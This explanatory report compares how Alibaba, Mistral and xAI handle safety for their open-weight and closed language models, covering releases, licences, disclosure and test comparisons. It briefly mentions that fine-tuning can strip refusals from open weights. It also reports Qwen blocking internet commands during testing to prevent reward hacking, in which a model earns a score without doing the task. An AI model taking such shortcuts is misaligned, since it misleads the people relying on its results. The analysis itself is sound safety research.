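# How Alibaba, Mistral and xAI divide safety work between their open and closed AI models

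## Which models the three companies open and which they keep closed

Alibaba, Mistral and xAI develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Alibaba is a Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing group that makes the Qwen models. Mistral is a French start-up founded in 2023. xAI is an American company that Elon Musk started the same year, and its chatbot is Grok. All three offer some models as free downloads (open models) and sell access to others through their own services (closed models). None appears to publish what it spends on making either kind safe, so outsiders have to work that out from documents, tests and incidents, which first requires knowing which models are open and which are closed. The split keeps changing. In the second half of 2026, Alibaba opened one flagship (the most capable model a company offers at a given time) and kept the next one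 closed, while Mistral opened its flagship about three weeks after putting it on sale.

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are produced by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model posts its weights for download, usually on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models much as GitHub hosts code. The weights of a closed model stay on the servers of the developer or a partner, and customers send text to the model and get text back through an app or an API, a connection that lets one program call another. API use is usually billed by the token, a fragment of a word.

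An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*, a full open-source release includes the source code and training data as well as the parameters. People in the industry routinely blur the two, and Musk has done so both when claiming to release open-source models and when denying that his company serves them. In August 2025 he called Grok 2.5 "open source" when xAI had released its weights. In November 2026, after CNBC reported that the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX owns, might drop its Chinese models, he replied on X, "We aren't serving open source models". Goodtech's *« Nous ne proposons pas de modèles open source »* pointed out that Cursor does serve Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, all Chinese models with open weights, and that it built its own Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Musk's reply may be true in the strict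 sense, but it doesn't make clear which models Cursor runs.

A developer can train safety into a model's weights, for instance by teaching it to refuse harmful requests, or put safeguards around them. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) describes the usual order of training: a long initial run, then supervised fine-tuning on sample prompts with ready-made answers, then reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs engineers want. Developers mostly teach refusals in the last two steps, and anyone who downloads the resulting model gets the effects of that training. A raw model from the initial run has had neither step.

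Hosted safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account bans that run on the developer's servers, and they do not come with downloaded weights. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A company can keep its guard model on its own servers or publish it for others to run, as Alibaba did with Qwen3Guard and Mistral with Shieldstral. A model card is a document that a developer publishes to describe a model. It may report safety tests, and longer versions are often called system cards. The companies follow no common format, and a card can be very short. For example, xAI's *Grok 2* page on Hugging Face has a download command, launch instructions and the name of the licence.

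### What a developer can still change after release

The developer of a closed model keeps nearly all control over it. The developer can retrain the model and release the new version under the old name, tighten a filter, rewrite the hidden instructions that precede each conversation, cut off an abusive customer or withdraw the model. Users get fixes without doing anything, and often without knowing about them.

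Mistral Large 4 went from closed to open within a month. Mistral released it through an API as a public preview on 6 October 2026 and kept training it. Mistral reported that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, from 28% to 41%. If someone had found a dangerous flaw in the preview during those weeks, Mistral could have fixed it for every user at once. On 29 October, Mistral published the improved version's weights. To fix a flaw in downloaded copies, it must now release a new file, which each holder must choose to install. Holders can keep the flawed version even if Mistral deletes the download page.

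Once a model's weights are released, other people can copy and modify them. The Hugging Face page for Grok 2 lists about 9,000 downloads in a month, seven fine-tuned descendants and ten quantized versions, which are compressed to run on smaller hardware. xAI controls none of these copies. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests, since fine-tuning can remove safety training the same way it was added.

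Once a model is open, the developer can control its use only through the law. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Grok-1 and Mistral Large 3, irrevocably allows anyone to use, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the notices. The licence lists no forbidden uses, so the developer has no contractual ground for objecting to what people do with the model. A custom licence reserves more rights, but it works only if the developer can find the person who broke it and thinks a lawsuit is worth the trouble. Licence terms also will not deter someone planning a crime.

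An advantage of open weights is that a hospital or ministry that has built a system on a downloaded model can keep using the same version even if the supplier changes or discontinues it. Mistral markets Large 4 on this basis, promising organisations the power to "own, customize, and control their AI".

Hardware limits that freedom. Grok 2 takes up roughly 500 gigabytes and needs eight graphics processors with more than 40 gigabytes of memory each, which a small company could rent. Qwen3.8-Max, the flagship that Alibaba opened in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is 2.4 terabytes, which would take thirty 80-gigabyte processors just to hold the weights. Most people will presumably use an open model this large through a company's servers. The host, which may or may not be Alibaba, then decides which filters to run. Hobbyists can strip the safety training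 from a small open model on a desktop computer. Removing it from a model this large takes a data-centre budget, although a group with that budget faces no other obstacle.

### Releases by date

The table lists the main releases. If a licence is marked "Unconfirmed", prospective users should check its terms in the files that come with the weights.

| Model | Date | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
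| **Alibaba** | | | |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | None |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 2026 | Closed | None |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open | Unconfirmed |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Closed | None |
| **Mistral** | | | |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | Open | Mistral Research License |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | Closed | None |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
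| Medium 3.5 | 2026 | Open | Unconfirmed |
| Large 4 | API 6 October 2026, weights 29 October | Open | Unconfirmed |
| **xAI** | | | |
| Grok-1 | Weights March 2024 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Grok 2 | In use 2024, weights August 2025 | Open | Grok 2 Community License |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Closed, opening promised | None |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Closed | None |

### Alibaba

For most of its history as a model developer, Alibaba has offered both open and closed models. The open Qwen models come in many sizes, most of them under Apache 2.0, and developers around the world build on them. The higher-tier Max models were available only through Alibaba's own services. In April 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3 as a family of downloadable models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. Five months later it launched Qwen3-Max without publishing the weights, as it had with Qwen2.5-Max in January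 2025. It also withheld the weights of Qwen3.7-Max in 2026.

Alibaba made an exception for Qwen3.8-Max, which it launched on 3 August 2026 through QwenCloud, its API service, and called the most capable Qwen so far. Quartz reported that Alibaba would release the weights a week later and had never before opened a model this large. The model is a mixture of experts, so only 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters are active at a time. This saves computing, but the hardware still has to hold the whole model.

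Alibaba released the weights of one flagship model but not those of the next, Qwen4-Max. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, after a limited preview that began on 11 November. Developers can use the model through QwenCloud, which charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Other customers can use it in Alibaba's Qwen Studio, QwenWork and Qoder apps.

Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts the new model with "earlier Qwen flagships", implying that those were all open. Qwen3.8-Max was open, but Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max were not. Quartz's phrase about scale refers to size rather than to the Max name, but it is consistent with this, because no Max model before Qwen3.8-Max seems to have had a public download. The mistake is easy to make because Alibaba's best Qwen model was often downloadable before the Max models took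 over the top of the range, and many people still associate the Qwen name with openness. The error makes Qwen4-Max look like a sudden retreat from a settled policy of openness, when Alibaba was returning to its usual practice after a single exception.

It is harder to say why Alibaba went back to closed weights. The reason may be commercial, though this is a guess. Stan reports that the average cost of a task on Work360, an internal Alibaba test, fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max, and rival hosts could resell such a cheap and capable model if they had the weights. Size cannot be the reason, because Qwen4-Max has the same total number of parameters as its open predecessor. The launch material also emphasizes safety, including the removal of training data that could build attack skills, but a company can do that work on an open model just as well.

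As of early December 2026, Alibaba keeps its best model closed, but its previous best is free to download. Smaller recent models, such as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, are also open.

### Mistral

Mistral became known in 2023 for small models released under Apache 2.0, then spent two years placing tighter restrictions on its larger ones. The first Mistral Large, released in February 2024, was closed. That July, Mistral published the weights of Large 2 under its own research licence, which let anyone download, study and modify the model for non-commercial purposes but required businesses to buy a separate licence to run it in production. An update in November 2024 had the same terms. These models were close to closed commercially, but they were open for safety purposes because restricting business use does not help Mistral recall copies or keep filters attached to them.

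Mistral kept Medium 3 fully closed in May 2025 but later loosened its policy. In December 2025 it released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. The Medium line was available only as a paid service until 2026, when Mistral opened Medium 3.5 for download.

Large 4, which Mistral nicknames Le Chonk, has a trillion parameters and handles both images and text. For 23 days in October 2026 it was a closed model in practice. Mistral described this period as time to collect feedback, train the model further, and test with cybersecurity firms how well it reproduced and patched software vulnerabilities. Whatever Mistral's motive, hosting the model first makes sense for safety, because a developer can see how real customers use and misuse a model while it can still restrict or withdraw access. It loses that control once it releases the weights. Three weeks is a short time for such observation,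 however, and Mistral released the weights of the retrained model, so observations from the preview apply to a slightly different version from the one people now have.

The models Mistral keeps closed are mostly older or more specialised. The company does not appear to have published the weights of Medium 3, its OCR models (which turn scanned documents into text) or recent versions of Codestral (which completes code as a programmer types). Mistral also hosts its assistant, Vibe, and its developer platform, Studio, along with any filters and monitoring it runs on them. None of these is a stronger general-purpose model than the one Mistral releases openly, whereas Alibaba and xAI both currently keep their best general-purpose model closed.

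### xAI

This report uses the name xAI because most of the history it covers predates the company's merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX acquired xAI in early February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to TechBriefly. The business took the name SpaceXAI in July. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reports that on 4 October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026) notes that Musk gave no date for the change. The models the company has released are still listed under xai-org on Hugging Face.

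On 17 March 2024, xAI released Grok-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 license. *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes it as the raw base model from a training phase that ended in October 2023, with no fine-tuning for dialogue or any other task. People who downloaded it therefore got a quite different model from the Grok that X subscribers were using. The snapshot was five months old at release, and xAI announced its successor, Grok-1.5, days later. Reporters often describe xAI as opening models once it has replaced them, which is only roughly true of Grok-1.

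Grok 2 fits the description much better. xAI trained and used it in 2024 and posted the weights in August 2025, when Grok 4 was already on sale. (Musk called the release Grok 2.5, but it is listed on Hugging Face as Grok 2.) Unlike Grok-1, it had been post-trained, which means it had gone through the later training steps that shape how a chatbot behaves, so the released weights include whatever safety training xAI gave it. In *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, Jiang presented the release as a challenge to China's lead in freely available models. The challenge was modest, because Alibaba was by then giving away models it had finished that spring.

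The terms were also tighter. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, research and non-commercial use are free, but commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines. The licence also bans using Grok 2 to develop or train other large AI models, and anyone who redistributes it must credit the source with the words "Powered by xAI". Deccan Chronicle quotes the AI engineer Tim Kellogg, who called the licence "custom with some anti-competitive terms". The ban on training other models protects xAI from competitors, and of these conditions only the guidelines for commercial users could have much to do with safety.

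In the same post, Musk promised that Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months", which meant around February 2026. That month a user on X asked whether the company would open Grok 3, and Musk answered "Yes". TechBriefly wrote that this confirmation fulfilled the pledge, but only releasing the weights would do so. No report of their release seems to have appeared by early December 2026, more than nine months after the date Musk gave. xAI may have uploaded them quietly, but that would be out of character, since Musk announced the Grok 2 release himself and the press picked it up within days. Protecting the current product cannot explain the delay, because Grok 3 dates from February 2025 and xAI has since replaced it several times.

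xAI's current flagship appears to be Grok 4.6, which the company launched on 12 August 2026, a month after the previous one. The model is closed. Customers pay $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, or twice that for a faster edition, and can also use the model in Cursor.

xAI has been freer with code than with weights. In January 2026 it published the recommendation algorithm that decides what X users see in their feeds. Later it opened the code of Grok Build, its command-line programming tool, a day after what the programmer Simon Willison described as a severe backlash from users. Access to that code lets outsiders check what the tool does on their own computers. It does not let them run or examine the current Grok models, which stay on the company's servers.

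## What outsiders can infer about where safety work goes

Safety effort means the staff time, computing and money a company puts into making a model safer and testing it. Outsiders can look at four things: inputs (the effort itself), products (the documents, classifiers and test sets it produces), model behaviour (how a model responds to harmful requests) and harm in use (what happens to people once the model is released).

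The effort a company puts into safety, the safety work it publishes, how its models behave and the harm they cause in use are only loosely connected. A company can spend heavily on filters that it never describes. A page of safety results might summarise months of testing or a single afternoon of it. A model may decline to explain a nerve agent because of safety training, because engineers removed the chemistry from its training data, or because it is too weak to know the answer. The harm depends heavily on how many people use the model. Qwen's download page for the open version of Qwen3.8-Max shows 978 downloads in a month. A popular chatbot with millions of users will produce more incidents than that model even if it is much safer per conversation.

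### Spending and headcount

None of the three companies appears to publish safety spending or safety headcount by model. The closest figure comes from xAI, which told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had four technical safety staff in the whole company. Three worked on long-term research, classifiers and preventing jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. The fourth worked on product safety. The institute did not ask which models the four worked on, and it asked only about researchers and engineers on dedicated safety teams, so the figure leaves out any lawyers and content moderators.

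That number is also old, though xAI may have given a newer one when it answered the institute's next survey. Jimmy Ba, the cofounder who led research and safety, left xAI in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). The institute sent out another survey that April for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), and Alibaba, Mistral and xAI did not answer it.

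Other evidence about xAI's staffing comes from leaks and job adverts. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee who told The Verge, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." Given the reply about four staff, the employee was probably criticising the company's priorities rather than saying it had no safety staff. SpaceXSI's *Member of Technical Staff*, an advert under the name that Musk announced for the company in October 2026, is more useful. It offers a job building real-time moderation for the images, video and audio that Grok generates. Outsiders can rarely link safety resources to one hosted product as they can here, although an advert shows only that the company wanted to hire someone.

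Financial filings reveal little more about where safety work goes. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* gives a $6.4 billion loss in 2025 for SpaceX's AI segment, which includes xAI, and $7.72 billion of AI capital spending in a single quarter. Those totals cover everything the segment does. Epoch AI, a research group, used detailed stock-market prospectuses from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai to divide their costs into research computing, computing for customers, staff and other, with no separate line for safety. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent $183 million on research computing and $72 million on staff.

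Outsiders face the same problem with the leading American laboratories. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) had to rely on a rough estimate for them, and suggested that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

### Why shared work has no single owner

Even full accounts would not show how a company divides safety work between its open and closed models, because much of that work serves both. Suppose a company does 12 units of safety work in a year. Eight go into work that both kinds of model use, such as test sets, cleaner training data and methods for teaching refusals. Three go into the closed model alone, for filters and abuse monitoring on the company's servers. One goes into the open model alone, perhaps to test how easily a stranger could retrain it to help with an attack.

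The closed line's share of the total then depends on who pays for the shared eight:

| How the company charges the shared work | Closed line | Open line | Closed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the open line | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Half to each | 7 | 5 | 58% |
| In proportion to each line's own work | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| All to the closed line | 11 | 1 | 92% |

The staff do the same work in every row, yet a company could honestly report the top row to look careful about its open models, and a critic could honestly cite the bottom row to accuse it of neglecting them. The most informative evidence is work that only one line needs, because that work would stop if the company dropped the line. In this example, dropping the closed model would end three units of work and dropping the open one would end one, however the accountants treat the other eight.

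Real safety work is harder to assign to open or closed models. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with two layers of safety work, one by the Qwen model team and one by Alibaba's security team. The model team's work presumably reaches both open and closed models. The security team's work seems more closely tied to the hosted services, but the institute doesn't break it down by open and closed models.

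In its launch post for Large 4, Mistral said that cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would test the hosted model before the weights were released, using "the same model with reduced moderation". Their findings could influence the weights that everyone later downloaded, so it would be misleading to count this testing as work on a closed model. The arrangement also implies that Mistral can reduce its moderation without retraining the model, so that moderation looks like work for the hosted service only.

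Some safety work is worth doing only for open models. OpenAI told the institute that it had tested gpt-oss, its open-weight model, by training it on biological and cyber tasks, and had published its findings on the worst-case risks. It did not run this test on the closed GPT-5.5 because it considers other tests adequate for a model whose weights it does not release. An open model can therefore need more testing before release than a closed one, even though it has fewer safeguards afterwards. In 2025 xAI answered that it had done no testing of this kind on its flagship at the time. The question did not cover older models, so outsiders can't tell from the answer whether xAI tested Grok 2 this way before releasing its weights the following month.

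Only closed models need their weights protected from theft, because open weights are free to download. Whether this protection counts as safety work depends on the definition, and including it would raise closed models' share. The institute does not try to assess spending on this protection because companies rarely disclose it.

### How much silence proves

Often, the only evidence outsiders have about a model's safety testing is that its developer published no results. How strongly this suggests that the developer did no testing depends on how often companies test their models without publishing the results.

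Take an observer who starts with even odds that a company ran no safety tests on a model. If it ran none, it will almost certainly publish none. Call that a 98% chance of silence, with 2% left over for a company that claims tests it never ran. Let *s* be the chance that a company which did test stays silent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

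probability of no tests, given silence = 0.98 / (0.98 + *s*)

An observer starts with a 50% chance that nobody tested and assumes that companies that don't test stay silent 98% of the time. If companies that test stay silent 60% of the time, silence raises the probability that nobody tested to 0.98 / 1.58, or about 62%, so the observer has learned little. If they stay silent only 10% of the time, the probability rises to 0.98 / 1.08, or about 91%, and silence is strong evidence that nobody tested.

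The value of *s* is unknown, but it seems to be high for many kinds of safety information. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers report scores on capability tests, while reporting on tests of responsible behaviour has not kept up. Companies disclose safety headcounts especially rarely. Of the five that answered the institute's 2026 survey, only Z.ai gave a number for its safety staff ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work but gave no numbers. If four in five companies that have a team keep quiet about it, the formula gives 55%, so a missing headcount is barely evidence. Z.ai itself, then called Zhipu, had refused to answer the year before, saying the matter was confidential.

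The same caution applies to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Seven companies submitted their own transparency reports for it. Alibaba, Mistral and xAI did not, so the Stanford team compiled reports on them. A company that didn't submit a report may still share information well. Anthropic didn't submit one either, and the Future of Life Institute gives it its highest grade for sharing information.

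Missing safety results are more informative when a company usually publishes them. If a developer publishes refusal scores for its closed model but none for an open model released the same month, a general reluctance to publish can't explain the gap. The omission suggests that the developer either didn't test the open model or tested it and disliked the results, but an outsider can't tell which.

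It is also easy to read too much into several missing test reports in a row. If three missing reports were independent, then with *s* at 60% the probability of no tests would rise from 62% to about 81%. But if a company never publishes safety results as a matter of policy, all three absences result from one decision, and the third adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

### Comparing matched pairs

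Outsiders can compare an open and a closed model, or two ways of using one model, from the same company and period. If the two behave differently and little else separates them, openness is a plausible explanation. Ideally, a company would build the same model twice, once for open release and once to keep closed, and let outsiders test both, but no company is going to do this.

A developer's open and closed models usually differ in more than openness. Alibaba's open Qwen3 models appeared five months before the closed Qwen3-Max, so a higher refusal rate in Qwen3-Max could reflect five more months of learning how to train refusals. Developers also tend to release small models openly and keep large ones closed, so a tester can mistake an effect of size for an effect of openness. A more capable model is better at spotting a disguised harmful request, but if it does comply, its answer is more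 useful to an attacker. Models can also refuse a request in English and grant it in another language, so both models need to be tested with the same prompts in the same languages. The licence affects who uses a model and for what, which matters more for harm in use than for laboratory tests. If the developer trains one version further, the comparison also includes the effects of that extra training.

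Qwen3.8-Max comes close to a good pair for comparing open and closed models, because people can use it as a service or download it. The two versions are the same size, and Alibaba (2026) planned only about a week between their releases, so date hardly matters. But Qwen describes the service only as "based on" the downloadable model. The service accepts images, can answer without first reasoning at length, handles a million tokens of text by default and has built-in tools. The download takes text only, always reasons before it answers and handles about 262,000 tokens unless the user extends it. It also has a custom licence, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

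A fair test would compare the service with the open model using text prompts of ordinary length, with reasoning switched on at the same level and no tools. If the service still refused more, the likely causes would be Alibaba's filters, hidden instructions, or extra training that Alibaba has not described. The test would not show which, although an instant refusal with no reasoning before it would suggest a filter.

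Outsiders can compare the hosted preview of Mistral Large 4 with the weights released later. The main confounder is the extra training in between, which raised the model's cyber-defence scores as well as its coding scores (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Mistral also replaced the preview's option to answer without reasoning with a low-reasoning mode. By Mistral's own measurements, refusals of malicious cyber requests rose from 95% to 97%. This doesn't show that opening a model makes it safer, because the extra training may have helped or the change may be noise. On a set of 100 prompts, it would amount to two answers. A cleaner comparison would test the final weights on a tester's own machines and the same version on Mistral's servers.

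Even with better testing, neither pair can show whether a company works harder on a model it means to keep closed. Alibaba and Mistral had each announced by the time they launched the service that they would release the weights, so their engineers were preparing an open model all along. The pairs can still show what hosting adds to a model.

The closest match for that question is probably the open Qwen3.8-Max and the closed Qwen4-Max. They are the same size, but Qwen4-Max benefits from whatever Alibaba learned in the three and a half months between them. xAI has no pair as close. It released Grok 2's weights a year after the model came out, and a comparison with Grok 4.6 also reflects about two years of progress.

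## What Alibaba publishes about the safety of open Qwen and closed Qwen-Max

Alibaba has published little about the safety of its recent Qwen models, open or closed, except for Qwen4-Max. When it launched this closed model in November 2026, it described steps to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. No open Qwen model seems to have come with a similar statement, which suggests that Alibaba takes more care over its closed models. But Alibaba said nothing about safety when it launched the earlier closed model Qwen3-Max, and the last flagship for which the Qwen team reported refusal results was an open model, in 2024.

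The table shows what Alibaba has published with each main release. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could give real help with something like a bioweapon or a cyberattack.

| Model | Weights | Safety training | Dangerous-capability tests | Refusal results | Outside safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 (2024) | Open | Described | None | Four categories | None |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | Some open, some closed | Described briefly | None | None | None |
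| Qwen3 (2025) | Open | Data labelled for safety | None | None | None |
| Qwen3-Max (2025) | Closed | None | None | None | None |
| Qwen3.7-Max (2026) | Closed | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | Open | None | None | None | None |
| Qwen4-Max (2026) | Closed | Cyber data removed, weapons training added | None known | None known | None known |

### The technical reports

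In the Qwen2 technical report of July 2024, the Qwen team said it wrote principles on safety and values and used them to produce examples of good and bad answers for training. It then tested three models with risky prompts in several languages and counted the harmful answers. The open Qwen2-72B-Instruct gave no harmful answers about illegal activity, but it answered harmfully to about 2.4% of prompts on fraud, 2.5% on privacy and 23% on pornography. OpenAI's closed GPT-4 did about the same or slightly worse, and an open Mistral model did worse in every category. These are everyday content risks, and the team reported no tests on weapons or hacking. The report does show that Alibaba was able and willing to publish refusal results for an open model.

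The Qwen2.5 report of December 2024 has less on safety. The team listed harmlessness among six criteria for judging answers during reinforcement learning, but gave no refusal results. The report covers the open models and the closed Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus, and the team described one training process for all of them. The safety work therefore seems to be shared, and an outsider can't attribute it to either the open or the closed models.

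Safety had nearly disappeared from Alibaba's technical reports by Qwen3, in May 2025. According to passages of the Qwen3 report quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, the team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of training text by educational value, field, domain and safety, to filter and mix the data better. The team did not explain what counted as unsafe or how much text it removed, and Stanford CRFM gave no credit for the description of the data processing because it had too little detail.

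The Qwen3 Technical Report covers the later stages of training at greater length but barely covers harm. The team lists six reasons for discarding answers when building the first set of worked examples, including wrong results, heavy repetition and obvious guesswork, but harmful content is not among them. The team describes preference training in the final stage as a way to make answers more helpful, more engaging and better in style. The results cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and multilingual skill but do not include refusal rates. The model cards for the open Qwen3 models similarly give benchmark scores and instructions for running the models.

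As the previous section argued, missing results are more informative when a company usually publishes them. Alibaba published safety results for Qwen2 and then stopped, so a general habit of secrecy can't fully explain their absence. Safety may have become a lower priority as competition on reasoning and coding increased. The work may also have moved elsewhere in the company, since the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) described a family of guard models a few months later.

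### The launches of Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max

Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max*, the model's launch post from September 2025, does not mention safety training, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It covers the model's size (over a trillion parameters), its coding and mathematics scores and how to connect to the API. It even reports that Alibaba cut the time lost to hardware failures to a fifth of what it had been for Qwen2.5-Max. If Alibaba saved its safety effort for closed models, this launch would have been a natural place to show it.

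Qwen3-Max may still have benefited from safety work on the open models. Alibaba Cloud says it trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, the same total as for the open Qwen3 family, and that the model's design follows theirs. If the two share most of their data, the safety labels on the Qwen3 text benefited both.

There is no known safety statement about Qwen3.7-Max either. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, links the closed weights to money, noting that Alibaba also began charging for its Qwen Code tool after a change in the Qwen team's leadership. If Alibaba withheld the weights to make money rather than because it thought them too dangerous to release, there is no particular reason to expect extra safety work on the model.

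### Qwen3.8-Max as a service and as a download

Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max while also selling the model as a service. A careful company would probably have told people on the download page what protection they would lose by running the model themselves.

Qwen's Hugging Face card has scores on 31 benchmarks and 20 notes on how the team ran them. None of the benchmarks tests for refusals, resistance to jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. The closest is probably HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, Alibaba had not published a technical report or model card for Qwen3.8-Max by mid-August. The Hugging Face page is a model card in the ordinary sense, but it lacks the risk assessment that readers of American companies' system cards would expect.

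Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max openly without publishing an assessment of whether it could help someone make a weapon. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that includes chemistry and biology, Qwen reports a score of 92.6% for both Qwen3.8-Max and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. A model that scores this high has enough scientific knowledge to make the risk worth testing, though the score doesn't show that the model could help in this way.

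The card's advice to deployers is about performance. Qwen recommends settings for the randomness of the output and allows up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning. It also warns that a setting meant to reduce repetition can make the model mix languages. Qwen mentions a possible, more serious problem only as a detail of how it ran one test. The model had to build a software project, and the team blocked commands that would have let it fetch the existing project from the internet. This was to prevent "reward hacking", which means earning a high score without doing the task. Anyone planning to let the model act on real computers would want to know how often it takes such shortcuts.

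The download also lacks the service's vision and built-in tools, and it handles shorter texts by default. Alibaba more likely left out vision to give customers a reason to pay for the larger model than to prevent harms such as identifying people in photographs. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, released at about the same time, came with its full capabilities under Apache 2.0. If Alibaba thought vision too risky to release, it would be unlikely to have included it in a model that runs on a laptop.

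The licence for the large model also protects revenue. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit Qwen. Companies that sell access to the model, or coding assistants built on it, need a separate licence once they make more than $50 million a year. As reported, none of these terms concerns misuse.

Qwen does not list filters among the service's extra features, but Alibaba does run them. Its company-wide policy page, *Model Governance*, describes moderation systems that detect and block unsafe prompts and outputs. Qwen could have said in the card that these systems do not come with the weights and linked to Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba already offers for free. That would have taken one sentence, so the omission was probably due more to inattention than to a tight budget.

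### The safety claims for Qwen4-Max

Stan reports that Alibaba says it kept Qwen4-Max training data for defensive cyber tasks, such as finding and fixing software flaws, and removed data aimed at improving attack skills. Alibaba says it also trained the model to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. AlternativeTo's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max, its most advanced AI model that cuts task costs* (2026) adds that the CBRN work involved dedicated datasets and measures in post-training.

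Accounts of the launch differ on how much Alibaba stressed safety. AlternativeTo called the emphasis on safety unusually heavy, and ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA que prioriza la ciberdefensa* (2026) put cyber defence in the headline. Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, covered the design and the savings without mentioning safety. Park (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, told Korean developers that the launch post's main themes were efficiency and professional uses.

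None of these accounts gives a safety figure, and Alibaba does not appear to have published one. Park did find Alibaba's results for 16 benchmarks and a chart showing that the base model predicts text 5% to 13% better than its predecessor. To support the cyber claim, Alibaba could have run Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max on the same test of attack skills and shown that the score fell while the defensive score did not. A refusal rate would have given some support to the CBRN claim.

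Without figures, it is hard to tell how much work it took to remove the attack data. It could have meant running a classifier over trillions of tokens, deleting whatever it flagged and checking that the model could still write good code. Or it could have meant leaving a few sets of hacking exercises out of reinforcement learning, which would take little work. Stan's description of data "aimed at boosting attack skills" fits the smaller task at least as well as the larger one, because people rarely write ordinary web pages to improve a model's skills.

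Also, the filtering can at best make attacks harder, because Alibaba deliberately kept the model's ability to find flaws. That choice is reasonable, since defenders need the help, but an attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, so the model can do part of the attacker's work too.

Stan places the changes after scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, including Cohere's October test of an open one. The dates make it unlikely that the filtering was a response to Cohere. Cohere made its test public on 26 October, and Alibaba opened the Qwen4-Max preview on 11 November. Sixteen days is far too short to retrain a model with 2.4 trillion parameters from scratch. If Alibaba filtered the main training data at all, it must have done so earlier, though it could have adjusted the post-training in that time.

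#### Why filtering would do more for an open model

Alibaba announced data filtering for a closed model, although filtering is one of the few safety methods that suit open models. Anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals. If the developer filters harmful knowledge out of the training data, they need data and expertise to put it back.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering is weaker protection for a model that can search the web. The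 result also may not carry over to hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming much more than virology does with ordinary biology.

On its own servers, by contrast, Alibaba backs up the training with filters and account bans. If the company were using each method where it helps most, it would have filtered the training data for Qwen3.8-Max first. It may have done so, but the model card contains no sign of it.

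The smaller Qwen4 models will be the next chance to find out. Alibaba has promised to release some with open weights, and Park quotes the launch post as saying they come from the same lineage and were made with the same generation of training techniques. Hugging Face had no Qwen4 weights on 17 November, and Alibaba had given no sizes or dates. If Alibaba trains the small models on the same filtered data, or on answers from Qwen4-Max, some of the safety work on the closed flagship will reach people who download them. The CBRN post-training is less certain to carry over, because developers often repeat that stage for each model.

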